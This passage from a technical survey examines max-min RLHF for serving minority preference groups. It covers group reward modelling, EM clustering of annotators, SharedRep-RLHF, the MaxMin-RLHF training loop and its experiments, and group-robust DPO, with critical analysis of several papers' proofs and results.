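At $\beta=20$ the penalty is so strong that the policy stays close to the reference policy, under which the minority is slightly worse off. The minority stays worse off even with all the weight on it, so the groups' rewards are not equal. Both groups get positive weight once $\beta$ falls below about 10. Under a very strong penalty, changing the weights hardly changes the groups' rewards, so the adversary puts all the weight on the group that does worst under the reference policy. This example shows the opposite of Son and colleagues' remark that a weak penalty concentrates the weight on one group, a claim their analysis does not establish.

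Language models normally sample their responses, so a lottery is less strange for them than it may sound. With many similar prompts, the policy could avoid randomizing by giving a response like C to ten prompts out of eleven and one like B to the eleventh, and both groups would have the same expected reward as before. Someone who sees only one answer still gets either B or C, not an average of the two.

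### Averaging before or after the minimum

Instead of averaging first, developers could take the minimum separately for each prompt, or for each response, as Coste and colleagues do with their ensembles:

$$\min_u\,\mathbb{E}_x\mathbb{E}_{y}[r_u]\;\;\ge\;\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\min_u\,\mathbb{E}_{y}[r_u]\big]\;\;\ge\;\;\mathbb{E}_x\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\min_u r_u\big].$$

The inequalities hold for every policy. The earlier the minimum is taken, the less a group's good result in one place can make up for a bad result in another.

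These objectives can favour different policies. In the three-response example, the lowest rewards of A, B and C are 0, 0 and 0.5, so taking the minimum over each response's rewards favours always choosing C. The lottery scores 0.455 by this standard because B counts as zero. The difference is larger in the example from Park and colleagues, where the response-level minimum selects the action worth (1, 1), which the lottery over the other two actions never uses.

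The prompt-level minimum and the max-min objective agree when there is only one prompt, but they can differ when there are two. Suppose users ask two questions equally often. For the first, the model can give an answer worth 1 to group 1 and 0.2 to group 2, or one worth 0.5 to both. For the second, it can give an answer worth 0.2 to group 1 and 1 to group 2, or one worth 0.5 to both. The max-min objective favours the unequal answers, which average 0.6 for each group. The prompt-level minimum favours the equal answers, which give each group 0.5, so both groups are worse off on average. However, the max-min policy serves group 2 badly whenever somebody asks the first question, which could be serious if that question is about medicine and the second is about films.

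The max-min objective has a single set of weights for all prompts, while the prompt-level version solves for new weights on each prompt. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that an adversary that can distort the reward independently on every prompt does best by finding the worst case for each prompt separately. The adversary in the max-min objective is weaker, because it cannot put its weight on group 1's reward for one prompt and on group 2's for the next.

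Research on reinforcement learning with several objectives has long distinguished these cases. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) calls the rule that averages first "scalarised expected returns" and the rule that scores each complete outcome first "expected scalarised returns". Both lead to the same policies for a weighted sum, so the question does not come up in ordinary RLHF. They can differ for other rules, including the minimum. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026) use the product of two rewards in *AETDICE*. Averaging first gives an even lottery between two lopsided actions a score of 25 and a fixed compromise a score of 16. Scoring each outcome first, on a logarithmic scale, lowers the lottery's score to the equivalent of 9 and leaves the compromise at 16.

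The appropriate order depends on how often people experience the results. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) contrast a company that processes large numbers of videos a day, where the average matters, with a patient who has a treatment once and cares about that one outcome. By this reasoning, the max-min objective suits groups whose members use a model often and for a range of purposes, but is less suitable where a single bad answer does lasting harm.

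Language models also reverse the usual order of computational difficulty. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes scoring each outcome first as the harder problem, and Kim and colleagues explain that this is because the best next action depends on the rewards the agent has already collected. This difficulty disappears in standard RLHF, where the reward models score a complete response once. A developer can define a new reward, $\min_u r_u(x,y)$, and run the usual pipeline on it. The max-min objective is harder because the training procedure has to track how every group is doing across prompts.

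Methods called "max-min" can therefore optimize different objectives. For comparison with their own method, Son and colleagues built a max-min version of Group Relative Policy Optimization that samples several responses to each prompt and trains on whichever reward has the lowest average for that prompt. They also tested a rule that samples several responses and returns the one whose lowest reward is highest, which takes the minimum for each response rather than for each prompt.

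## Learning a separate reward model for each group

The max-min objective requires a reward function for each group, but developers start with only comparisons. If they know each annotator's group, they can split the comparisons by group and fit a Bradley–Terry reward model to each part. Otherwise, they must learn the groups and their reward functions at the same time. Either way, a small group supplies little data, which is a problem for a method meant to protect minorities.

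### Known and unknown groups

Group labels usually come from what annotators report about themselves, such as their age or country. Such labels make it clear whom the method protects. But people with the same label may want different things, and a reward model for such a group repeats the pooling problem on a smaller scale. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that when the text features follow a normal distribution, the pooled fit is proportional to a weighted average of people's individual reward parameters, with less weight on people whose preferences are firmer.

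Developers can avoid group labels by inferring the groups from people's choices, but they need several choices from each annotator. In the earlier example, where the majority and the minority prefer response 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, response 1 wins 74% of the time. The same would be true in a uniform population where everyone prefers it with probability 0.74. If each annotator judges only this one pair once, developers cannot distinguish the two populations, however much data they collect. If each annotator judges two such pairs, 82% of them choose the same way both times in the divided population, compared with 62% in the uniform one.

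### The expectation-maximization procedure

Chakraborty and colleagues use a version of expectation-maximization (EM), a standard way to fit a model when some of its variables are hidden. Here the hidden variable is each annotator's group. The developer fixes the number of groups, starts with one reward model for each, and alternates two steps:

1. Assign each annotator $h$ to the reward model that best explains all of that annotator's choices $\mathcal{D}_h$ together:

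$$u(h)=\arg\max_u \sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\in\mathcal{D}_h}\log\sigma\big(r_u(x,y_w)-r_u(x,y_l)\big).$$

2. Refit each reward model, with the usual loss, on the comparisons of the annotators assigned to it.

The procedure resembles k-means clustering, with reward models in place of cluster centres. If refitting finds the best parameters, neither step can increase the total loss, so the procedure eventually converges. The resulting grouping depends on the starting models and may be poor. If the starting models are identical, the first step has no basis for putting people in different groups.

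Chakraborty and colleagues tested the procedure on annotators simulated by GPT-4. For each of three pairs of groups, they mixed 30 training annotators from each group, with different instructions for the two groups, and fitted two reward models. After the fourth iteration, every annotator was in the correct cluster.

This case was easy because the number of reward models matched the true number of groups, the groups were the same size, and each simulated annotator followed a single instruction. The test therefore doesn't show whether the procedure can find a minority, how a developer should choose the number of groups, or what happens to people who agree partly with one group and partly with another.

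It also does not show how many labels each annotator must provide. Suppose the reward models are already correct and the two groups prefer response 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. With five such comparisons per annotator, the first step assigns fewer than 1% of annotators to the wrong group. If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, it assigns 41% to the wrong group, which is little better than guessing.

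Even an error rate below 1% is a problem when the minority is very small. If the minority makes up 1% of annotators, the misplaced members of the majority are almost as numerous as the whole minority and fill 46% of its cluster. This happens because the assignment rule ignores group sizes. A rule that accounted for them would reduce the 46% to about 5%, but would put 8% of the minority in the majority's cluster.

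Aouad and colleagues ran the same procedure on a harder problem. They used 200 simulated people, each built from a real American's answers to about 500 survey questions, and had GPT-4o-mini estimate how likely each one was to prefer one answer to another. The estimates for two people differed by 10 percentage points on average. They then drew 4,000 users from the 200, with five comparisons each. Two clusters recovered the population's average reward better than a single pooled model, but the results got worse with three or five clusters, probably because each cluster had less data or the procedure settled on a poor grouping. They did not measure how well the worst-off group fared.

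Real annotators may give such a procedure even less to work with, given how little Eldagla and colleagues gained from personal corrections.

### How many groups?

Splitting a group can lower the minimum reward that the max-min objective maximizes, but never raise it, because the group's expected reward is the weighted average of its subgroups' rewards. If every annotator were a separate group, training would optimize the policy for the least satisfied annotator, who might have answered carelessly.

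Estimation errors make this worse. Suppose all groups are equally well off, but each estimated reward has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of two estimates is then 0.06 too low on average, and the lowest of ten is 0.15 too low. With more groups, training is more likely to use the reward of a group that only appears to be worst off.

Annotators may also misreport their preferences to influence a model that has to serve everyone, as Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) warn in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. Because the max-min objective ignores group size, a few annotators who coordinate their answers and end up in their own cluster would count as much as all the others together. A minimum group size would reduce this risk but also exclude small groups with genuine preferences.

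### Why small groups get poor reward models

Even with correct labels, a reward model trained on few comparisons is inaccurate. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, use a known bound to show how the error depends on a group's size. They assume a linear reward, $r_u(x,y)=\langle\phi(x,y),\theta_u\rangle$, where $\phi$ is a fixed vector of $d$ text features. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate $\hat\theta_u$ satisfies

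$$\|\hat\theta_u-\theta_u\|_{\Sigma_u+\lambda I}\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 N_u}+\lambda B^2}.$$

Here $N_u$ is the number of comparisons from group $u$, and $B$ limits the size of the parameters. The constant $\gamma$ is small if some choices can be nearly certain, and $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. The matrix $\Sigma_u$ records which differences between responses the group's comparisons cover. If the minority never compared a long answer with a short one, the bound barely limits the error in estimating how much its members value length.

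When $\lambda$ is small, the bound shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons from the group. The bound for a group with 1% of the comparisons is ten times as large as the bound for the full dataset, and for a group with 20% it is 2.2 times as large. Halving a group's bound takes four times as many comparisons from that group, and adding comparisons from the majority does not reduce it.

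Mukherjee and colleagues looked for this effect by repeating an experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, in which a language model continues film reviews from the IMDb website. The majority wanted positive reviews and the minority wanted short ones. As the minority's share fell from 20% to 1%, MaxMin-RLHF served it worse and worse compared with a policy trained on the true rewards. The minority's score came near the majority's only when the minority made up about 20% of the data. This threshold comes from one task and a small model, and may differ for other tasks.

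### SharedRep-RLHF

The remedy that Mukherjee and colleagues propose, SharedRep-RLHF, learns from all the data what the groups have in common. Each group's parameters become

$$\theta_u = B\,w_u,$$

where the matrix $B$ has $K$ columns, each a direction in the space of text features, and is the same for everyone. The mixing weights $w_u$ are non-negative, add up to 1, and are specific to the group. In practice, developers add one shared linear layer to the language model that computes the features, and then one output per group. They train both parts together on everyone's comparisons, and each comparison updates the shared layer and the output of the annotator's own group. The method needs to know which group each annotator belongs to, so a developer without labels would have to run a clustering procedure first.

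The main experiments compare the two methods on film reviews and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For the film reviews, the majority's score now depended only on brevity, while the minority's was 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity. In mathematics, correctness made up 20% of both groups' scores. The other 80% was brevity for the majority and explanation through guiding questions for the minority. The table gives the minority's average score.

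| Minority share | Film reviews: MaxMin-RLHF | Film reviews: SharedRep-RLHF | Mathematics: MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics: SharedRep-RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

SharedRep-RLHF and MaxMin-RLHF both score well below a max-min policy trained on the true rewards, which scores 0.81 on film reviews and 0.41 on mathematics. SharedRep-RLHF does better than MaxMin-RLHF at every minority share on film reviews and at shares up to 10% in mathematics. MaxMin-RLHF does better in mathematics at 15% and 20%, where the minority has more data of its own.

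The mathematics results do not clearly show the square-root effect. MaxMin-RLHF scores lower with 5% of the data than with 1%, and SharedRep-RLHF declines slightly as the minority grows. The published error margins are only a few thousandths, so they probably exclude variation between training runs, which could explain much of this pattern.

The extended version of *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) also reports scores for the majority. On film reviews, where the minority supplied 1% of the data, MaxMin-RLHF gives the majority a score of 0.45, lower than the minority's 0.59. SharedRep-RLHF raises the majority's score to 0.69. An inaccurate reward model for a small group can apparently harm everyone, because max-min training optimizes whichever reward model's score is lowest, even if that model is unreliable.

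A third experiment used dialogues in which the majority cared mostly about harmlessness and the minority only about helpfulness. With a 1% minority, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's score from −0.04 to 0.02 but lowered the majority's from −0.12 to −0.33. This is a worse result by the max-min standard, because the majority's score was the lowest and it fell.

### Where the gain comes from

For SharedRep-RLHF, Mukherjee and colleagues state an error bound of the same form as the one above, but with the size $N$ of the whole dataset in place of $N_u$. If this were correct, a group with 1% of the data would get a reward model as accurate as the majority's.

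The claim cannot be correct in general. With two groups and $K=2$, a developer can make any two separate parameter vectors $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ the columns of $B$ and give each group a weight of 1 on its own column. The shared matrix then imposes no restriction, so the best fit is the same pair of separate fits that MaxMin-RLHF would find from the same features. The mistake in the proof is treating the estimation error as the same for every group when summing over the dataset.

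This applies to the film-review and mathematics experiments because both had two groups, with $K=2$ and $K=16$. The improvement must therefore have another cause, possibly that training stopped before reaching the best fit. By then, the majority's comparisons would have shaped the shared layer, and the model would have had less chance to overfit the minority's few comparisons.

Sharing is better justified when there are more groups than columns. With 20 groups and $K=2$, every group's parameters lie on a line between the same two columns, so only one number per group has to be estimated from that group's own comparisons. The estimate still improves only as the group's own data grows, but estimating one number takes far less data than estimating hundreds. However, a group whose preferences lie off the line gets the wrong reward no matter how much data it supplies.

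Mukherjee and colleagues also state a theorem that SharedRep-RLHF outperforms MaxMin-RLHF. Besides linear rewards, it assumes that every prompt has a positive probability and that, for all allowed parameters, there is a prompt on which any two responses differ in reward by at least a fixed positive amount. The last assumption fails as written, because the allowed parameters include $B=0$, which gives every response a reward of zero. The evidence for the method therefore comes from the experiments.

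### How much data it takes to find the worst-off group

Max-min training also has to identify which group is worst off. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate how much data this takes, assuming linear rewards with bounded features and parameters. They start from the ideal policy for each group alone and calculate its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its responses are. According to one of their lemmas, the worst-off group is the one whose ideal policy has the highest entropy. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest difference in entropy between that group and any other. The number of comparisons needed then grows in proportion to

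$$\left(\frac{\log|\mathcal{Y}|+2}{\Delta}\right)^{4},$$

where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible responses. When the gap is small there is an additional logarithmic factor, so halving the gap multiplies the requirement by at least 16. Ordinary RLHF has its own requirement, which grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ for a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best one. The larger of the two requirements applies.

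The lemma about entropy is false. Adding 10 to all of a group's rewards makes the group better off by 10 under every policy, but doesn't change its ideal policy or that policy's entropy. Entropy alone therefore cannot identify the worst-off group. The proof fails because it drops the normalizing term $\log Z(x)$, which differs between groups.

The fourth power is also too pessimistic, even for the entropy gap. The error in the rewards shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$. The proof bounds the KL divergence between the true and estimated ideal policies by a multiple of this error. It then bounds the error in entropy by roughly the square root of the divergence, which gives a bound that shrinks as $N^{-1/4}$. But for small errors, the divergence grows with the square of the error in the rewards. With this correction, the required $N$ would grow roughly as $1/\Delta^2$, the usual rate for telling two averages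 apart.

The theorem also requires a single worst-off group, but several groups often tie for the lowest reward at the max-min policy. Noisy reward models can still direct training towards the wrong group, and the theorem does not give a usable estimate of how much data would prevent this.

### Overlapping groups and individual rewards

Some methods share information between people without first grouping them. Park, Liu and colleagues learn a common representation from everyone's comparisons, plus a short parameter vector for each person. If individual data are too scarce for this, they fit one reward model per cluster, which fits each member less closely but is more stable. Their analysis assumes that each person's true reward has this form and that people's parameter vectors together span all the dimensions of the representation. The second assumption ensures that the pooled data contain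 information about every dimension. They contain little about a quality that only a tiny minority cares about, so the assumption is least secure there.

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) combines a shared representation with soft cluster assignments. Each user counts mainly towards one cluster but has a small positive weight in the others, which makes the reward models of small clusters more stable. The smaller the smallest group is, the smaller this weight has to be. If the minority is 1% of users and everyone has a weight of 0.01 in the other cluster, the majority supplies about half of the training weight for the minority's reward model.

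*MiCRo* (2025) assigns each annotation, rather than each annotator, to one of $K$ hidden subpopulations, with probabilities that depend on the prompt. The developer still chooses $K$. The same person can therefore want brevity in coding answers and detail in medical ones. But a subpopulation is then a way of judging answers, which many people may use some of the time. Raising the lowest reward across subpopulations would improve answers under the way of judging that scores them lowest, but would not guarantee any particular person a better result.

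Other methods use no fixed set of groups. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) trains an encoder that turns a set of comparisons from one user into a hidden variable, and a reward model that takes this variable as an input. The method can represent users who fall between two groups, and it needs neither group labels nor a preset number of groups. The max-min objective takes its minimum over a list of reward functions, but this method produces a continuous range of them. For max-min training, a developer would have to select some points from that range, and the objective would not protect preferences far from all of them.

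## Training the policy on the worst-off group's reward

Once every group has a reward model, the developer trains one policy on all of them. Computing the exact max-min solution is infeasible for a real language model, so Chakraborty and colleagues approximate it with a reinforcement learning loop that trains on one group's reward at a time.

### The training loop

Starting from the reference policy, MaxMin-RLHF repeats three steps:

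1. Sample responses from the current policy $\pi_t$, score each one with every group's reward model, and average the scores. This gives an estimate $\hat R_u(\pi_t)$ of each group's expected reward.
2. Pick the group with the lowest estimate, $u_t=\arg\min_u \hat R_u(\pi_t)$.
3. Take a PPO step that increases $\mathbb{E}[r_{u_t}(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$.

PPO makes responses that scored well more likely. It keeps each step small by removing the incentive to change a probability by more than a set fraction, typically 20%. Developers can use other algorithms in step 3, such as Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes as the mainstream choice by now. Mukherjee and colleagues used it for two of their three max-min experiments.

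The loop works because, as long as one group is clearly worst off, a small change in the policy changes the minimum by exactly as much as it changes that group's expected reward. Improving the policy for that group therefore improves the max-min objective. The KL penalty is the same for all groups, so it does not affect the choice in step 2. The extra computation compared with ordinary RLHF comes mostly from scoring each response with several reward models.

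If the steps are small, alternating between two groups has nearly the same effect as training on a weighted sum of their rewards, where each group's weight is its share of the updates. The exact solution is also defined by a weighted sum. In the earlier example with three responses and no KL penalty, the worst-case weights were 6/11 for the minority and 5/11 for the majority, so a loop with very small steps would settle into about six updates for the minority to every five for the majority.

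### Near ties and noisy estimates

When two groups are nearly tied, a training step that helps one can make the other the worst off, and the next step then undoes the first. Successful training usually leads to a tie, because all groups with positive weight have the same expected reward at the max-min solution.

Suppose there are two groups that prefer different responses, and each group's reward is 1 for the response it prefers and 0 for the other. The reference policy gives each response half the time. This is also the max-min policy, with an expected reward of 0.5 for both groups. Let $\beta=0.1$, and let each update multiply the odds of the chosen group's preferred response by 2.7, apart from a small pull back towards the reference policy. The loop starts at the max-min policy but leaves it at the first update, because it has to choose one group even when they are tied. It ends up alternating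 between giving the first response 63% and 37% of the time, so one group always has an expected reward of only 0.37. With steps a tenth as large, the lower reward is 0.49. Even with large steps, the average policy over many updates is close to the max-min policy, but developers normally deploy a single checkpoint, which favours the group chosen in the last update.

Gradually changing weights would avoid this. The developer keeps a weight $w_u$ for each group, trains on the weighted sum of the rewards, and updates the weights before each policy step:

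$$w_u\;\leftarrow\;\frac{w_u\,e^{-\gamma \hat R_u(\pi_t)}}{\sum_v w_v\,e^{-\gamma \hat R_v(\pi_t)}}.$$

Groups with low rewards gain weight, at a speed set by $\gamma$. In the example, with the larger steps and $\gamma=1$, the policy settles at an even split. With a very large $\gamma$, the weight again switches abruptly between groups and the policy oscillates. Without the KL penalty, the weights and the policy would keep circling the solution. Wang and colleagues use an exponential update of this kind to find weights for combining trained models, but the published MaxMin-RLHF algorithm switches abruptly between groups.

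Noise in the estimates can also make the loop pick the wrong group. Suppose one group is worse off by 0.1, and the difference between the two groups' scores for a response has a standard deviation of 1. The loop then picks the wrong group about 5% of the time if it uses 256 responses for the estimate, and about 29% of the time if it uses 32. Mukherjee and colleagues trained with batches of these two sizes.

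Such mistakes do limited damage when they are random, because they are most common when the groups are nearly tied and the choice between them matters little. Gradual weights also help, since they depend on many batches rather than only the latest. Neither of these limits the damage from a systematic error in a reward model, which biases the choice in the same direction every time. Mukherjee and colleagues subtract a penalty for uncertain rewards from the training objective, but the penalty is the same for all groups, so it does not change which group appears to be worst off.

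### Film reviews with GPT-2

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the loop by training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue film reviews. In 80% of the preference data, the preferred review was the one a sentiment classifier rated as more positive, and in the other 20% it was the shorter one. A policy trained on a single pooled reward wrote positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

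In this experiment, a short, positive review satisfied everyone, because the majority did not care about length and the minority did not care about sentiment. Even the pooled reward should have favoured brevity slightly, since nobody in the data preferred long reviews, but this preference was apparently too weak to affect the policy much. The experiment shows that max-min training can recover a preference that has little effect under pooling, but not how the method handles a preference that others oppose.

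Which preference the policy neglects may also depend on the set-up. When Wang and colleagues repeated the task with Llama 3.2 3B, their single-reward policy neglected positive sentiment instead.

### Three pairs of simulated groups

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of groups. In P1, the pair from the earlier test of pooled reward models, group A wanted answers for elementary school students and group B wanted answers for PhD students. In P2, A wanted concise answers and B wanted very informative ones with all the background. In P3, A wanted friendly, funny answers and B wanted unfriendly ones. GPT-4 simulated all the annotators.

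For comparison, Chakraborty and colleagues trained policies on a single reward, using data from A and B in ratios from 1:1 to 10:1. They then used GPT-4 to compare each policy's answers to 50 test prompts with those of the original Tulu2-7B, judging by each group's wishes in turn. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained policy won.

| Group | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, 1:1 | 2:1 | 6:1 | 10:1 |
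| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P1, A (simple) | 57.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 54.8 | 55.1 |
| P1, B (expert) | 60.0 | 52.0 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 45.1 |
| P2, A (concise) | 54.5 | 53.7 | 55.6 | 52.1 | 54.0 |
| P2, B (informative) | 56.0 | 54.0 | 51.7 | 49.4 | 46.0 |
| P3, A (friendly) | 57.8 | 55.9 | 55.6 | 58.1 | 56.0 |
| P3, B (unfriendly) | 55.6 | 52.6 | 48.9 | 46.7 | 45.0 |

Compared with a single reward trained at 10:1, MaxMin-RLHF raises group B's win rate by 15 points in P1, 10 in P2 and 11 in P3. The reward models for MaxMin-RLHF were apparently trained on equal numbers of annotators from both groups, so much of this gain probably comes from the data rather than the objective. A single reward trained at 1:1 is the fairer baseline, and it closes 46% of the gap in P1, 80% in P2 and 72% in P3. MaxMin-RLHF's win rate for group B is still higher than this baseline's by 8, 2 and 3 points.

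Differences of this size are hard to distinguish from chance. With 50 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. The difference between two win rates has a standard error of up to 10 points, or somewhat less if both policies tend to win on the same prompts. Even the 15-point gain in P1 is not conclusive by itself. The results are more convincing together, because group B does better under MaxMin-RLHF than under any of the four single-reward policies in all three pairs. MaxMin-RLHF therefore probably has a real advantage over strongly skewed training. Its advantage over balanced training averages about 4 points for group B, which could easily be noise.

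The majority, group A, also loses surprisingly little. Its win rate under MaxMin-RLHF is higher than under the 10:1 policy in all three pairs, and at most about one point below its best result under any single reward. If the two groups' preferences were truly opposed, helping group B should have lowered group A's win rate.

P3 is the most puzzling case. An answer can hardly be friendly and unfriendly at once, yet the max-min policy beat the original model in more than half of the comparisons for both groups. The balanced single-reward policy also won more than half of its comparisons for every group. Any of this training may have improved the answers in ways that GPT-4 rated higher whichever instruction it was following, or the policy may have been friendly on some prompts and unfriendly on others. In either case, the groups' preferences, as GPT-4 applied them, were partly compatible.

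GPT-4 was both the annotator and the judge, so the policy may have learned features that GPT-4 associates with an instruction, such as technical vocabulary for the PhD student, but that real PhD students might not value.

### Later comparisons

Later researchers have used MaxMin-RLHF as a baseline on newer models, with less favourable results. Wang and colleagues used it to train Qwen 2.5 7B for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, with an existing reward model for each. They put the rewards on a common scale and trained with PPO. They then used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to compare the trained model's answers with those it gave before preference training.

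With $\beta=0.1$, the max-min policy's lowest win rate was 44.6%, for helpfulness. A much simpler method, which trains a separate model for each objective and averages the three models' parameters with equal weights, had a lowest win rate of 44.8%. With $\beta=0.5$, the lowest win rates were 46.1% for max-min and 50.0% for the averaged model. Even a policy trained only to be helpful had a higher minimum than max-min in that setting, at 47.6%. MPO, the method that Wang and colleagues propose for combining trained models, had the highest minimum in both settings, 46.3% with $\beta=0.1$ and 53.1% with $\beta=0.5$.

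The judges thus found the max-min policy less helpful than the untrained model, although training was supposed to raise whichever objective was lowest. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the max-min objective. The separate models learned from preference pairs through DPO, while the max-min policy learned from existing reward models, whose scores may not match GPT-4's judgments of helpfulness. A policy trained with PPO on the average of the same three rewards would have been the most direct comparison, but none was included.

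On film reviews, the max-min policies that Mukherjee and colleagues trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 for the minority and 0.85 for the majority. With learned rewards and a minority share of 20%, MaxMin-RLHF scored 0.67 for the minority and 0.52 for the majority. The training loop therefore seems to work on this task, and most of the shortfall comes from inaccurate reward models. With learned rewards, the majority scored lower than the minority at all four minority shares tested, from 1% to 20%, even though it supplied most of the data.

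In mathematics, the minority scored 0.41 and the majority 0.78 even with the true rewards. An unequal result can be optimal if no allowed policy raises the lower score, but training may also have stopped short of the optimum. Mukherjee and colleagues did not train a policy on a single pooled reward for comparison, so their experiments cannot show whether max-min training does better than pooling.

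Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, come closest to a test on human data. They used answers to the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys, which contain 2,554 multiple-choice questions, and treated each country as a group. A separate small model for each country predicted how its people would answer. Gemma 2 2B then estimated the share of people choosing each option, or ranked the options by popularity. Its reward from each country depended on how well its answer matched that country's predicted answers. They took the minimum across countries separately for each question, so their objective is the prompt-level minimum, which is not exactly the objective of MaxMin-RLHF.

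Training on the minimum did not consistently help the worst-served country. In the ranking task, when the reward was for putting options in the right positions, the worst-served country scored 0.44 under the minimum and 0.47 under the average. When the reward was rank correlation, it scored slightly higher under the minimum, at 0.43 compared with 0.40. When the model estimated shares and the reward measured the distance between the two distributions, the worst-served country's distance was 0.06 under both rules.

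Srewa and colleagues also tried weights that grow for countries the policy has served badly so far, which resembles the gradual scheme above. With the reward for correct positions, this produced the highest average score, 0.61, but the worst-served country scored 0.45, still below the 0.47 from plain averaging. (The paper's text credits the adaptive weights with the best worst-case results, but several of the scores it quotes are averages.)

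The differences may be small partly because the countries did not disagree enough. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that these survey data may make it relatively easy to satisfy every group. Their average also weights each country equally, whatever its population. They are therefore comparing the minimum with equal weighting, much like the comparison with the 1:1 baseline in the Tulu2-7B experiment, where the advantage of max-min training was also small.

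## Group-robust training without a reward model

MaxMin-RLHF needs a reward model for every group, and on film reviews most of its shortfall came from inaccurate reward models. DPO trains the policy directly on comparisons, so it has no separate reward score for identifying the worst-off group. Ramesh and colleagues instead use the DPO loss to find the group whose choices the policy predicts worst, and they train hardest on that group's comparisons. This approach comes from research on classifiers.

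### Group distributionally robust optimization

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) makes the largest group loss as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\; L_g(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ are the model's parameters and $L_g$ is the average loss on the examples from group $g$. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, applied it to classifiers that learn misleading shortcuts. In one of their tasks, a network had to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed blond men. Ordinary training on the average loss gave an accuracy of 94.8% overall, but 41.1% on the worst group.

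Group DRO by itself left accuracy on the worst group unchanged at 41.1%. The network was large enough to fit every training photograph, so the training loss was near zero for all groups and there was no worst group left to improve. The errors appeared only on new photographs. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, before the network could fit everything, group DRO reached 88.3% on the worst group, compared with 25.0% for ordinary training. Its overall accuracy was about 3 points lower.

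A simpler approach gives small groups a larger fixed weight. This worked nearly as well on the photographs but failed on the language task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Fixed weights gave the worst group an accuracy of 64.8%, slightly below the 66.4% from ordinary training, while group DRO reached 77.7%. Small groups are not always the hardest to learn, so weights based on size alone can overcorrect.

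### The GR-DPO objective and algorithm

GR-DPO applies the same rule to the DPO loss:

$$\min_\pi\;\max_g\; L_g(\pi),\qquad L_g(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x_g,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}_g}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h_\pi(x_g,y_w,y_l)\big)\big],$$

$$h_\pi(x_g,y_w,y_l)=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x_g)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x_g)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x_g)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x_g)}.$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_g$ contains the comparisons from group $g$, and $x_g$ is the prompt with the group's name added. The quantity $h_\pi$ measures how strongly training has favoured the winning response over the losing one.

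As with the max-min objective, the worst case is equivalent to a choice of weights $\alpha_g$ by an adversary, who now tries to make the weighted loss as high as possible. The algorithm updates the weights and the policy in turn. With $N$ comparisons in total and $N_g$ from group $g$, each round has four steps:

1. Draw one comparison at random from the whole dataset, and let $g$ be its group and $\ell$ its loss.
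2. Multiply the group's weight $\alpha_g$ by $\exp(\eta_\alpha N\ell/N_g)$, where $\eta_\alpha$ is a step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Take a gradient step that reduces $\ell$, with the size of the step multiplied by $\alpha_g N/N_g$.

(Ramesh and colleagues leave out the minus sign of the loss when they describe the algorithm. Without it, the updates would lower the weight of the worst-served group and make the losing responses more likely.)

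The factor $N/N_g$ corrects for group size. A group with 1% of the data comes up in 1% of the draws, but each of its draws counts a hundred times as much. Averaged over many draws, the logarithm of a group's weight therefore grows in proportion to the group's average loss, regardless of how large the group is.

Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their average losses are 0.4 and 0.9, and the step size is 0.5. Updating both groups once multiplies their weights by $e^{0.2}=1.22$ and $e^{0.45}=1.57$. After rescaling to sum to 1, the weights are 0.44 and 0.56. If the losses stayed the same, the second group would have a weight of 0.92 after ten updates. Sagawa and colleagues found that changing the weights gradually was more stable than always switching to the worst group, which is the rule MaxMin-RLHF uses.

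Ramesh and colleagues prove that the worst-group loss of the policy parameters averaged over $T$ rounds approaches its minimum at the rate $1/\sqrt{T}$. The proof assumes that the loss is convex and that the loss, its gradients and the parameters are bounded. These conditions hold for log-linear policies, in which the log-probability of a response is a linear function of fixed features, up to a normalizing constant. Training only the last layer of a language model gives such a policy, but training all the layers does not.

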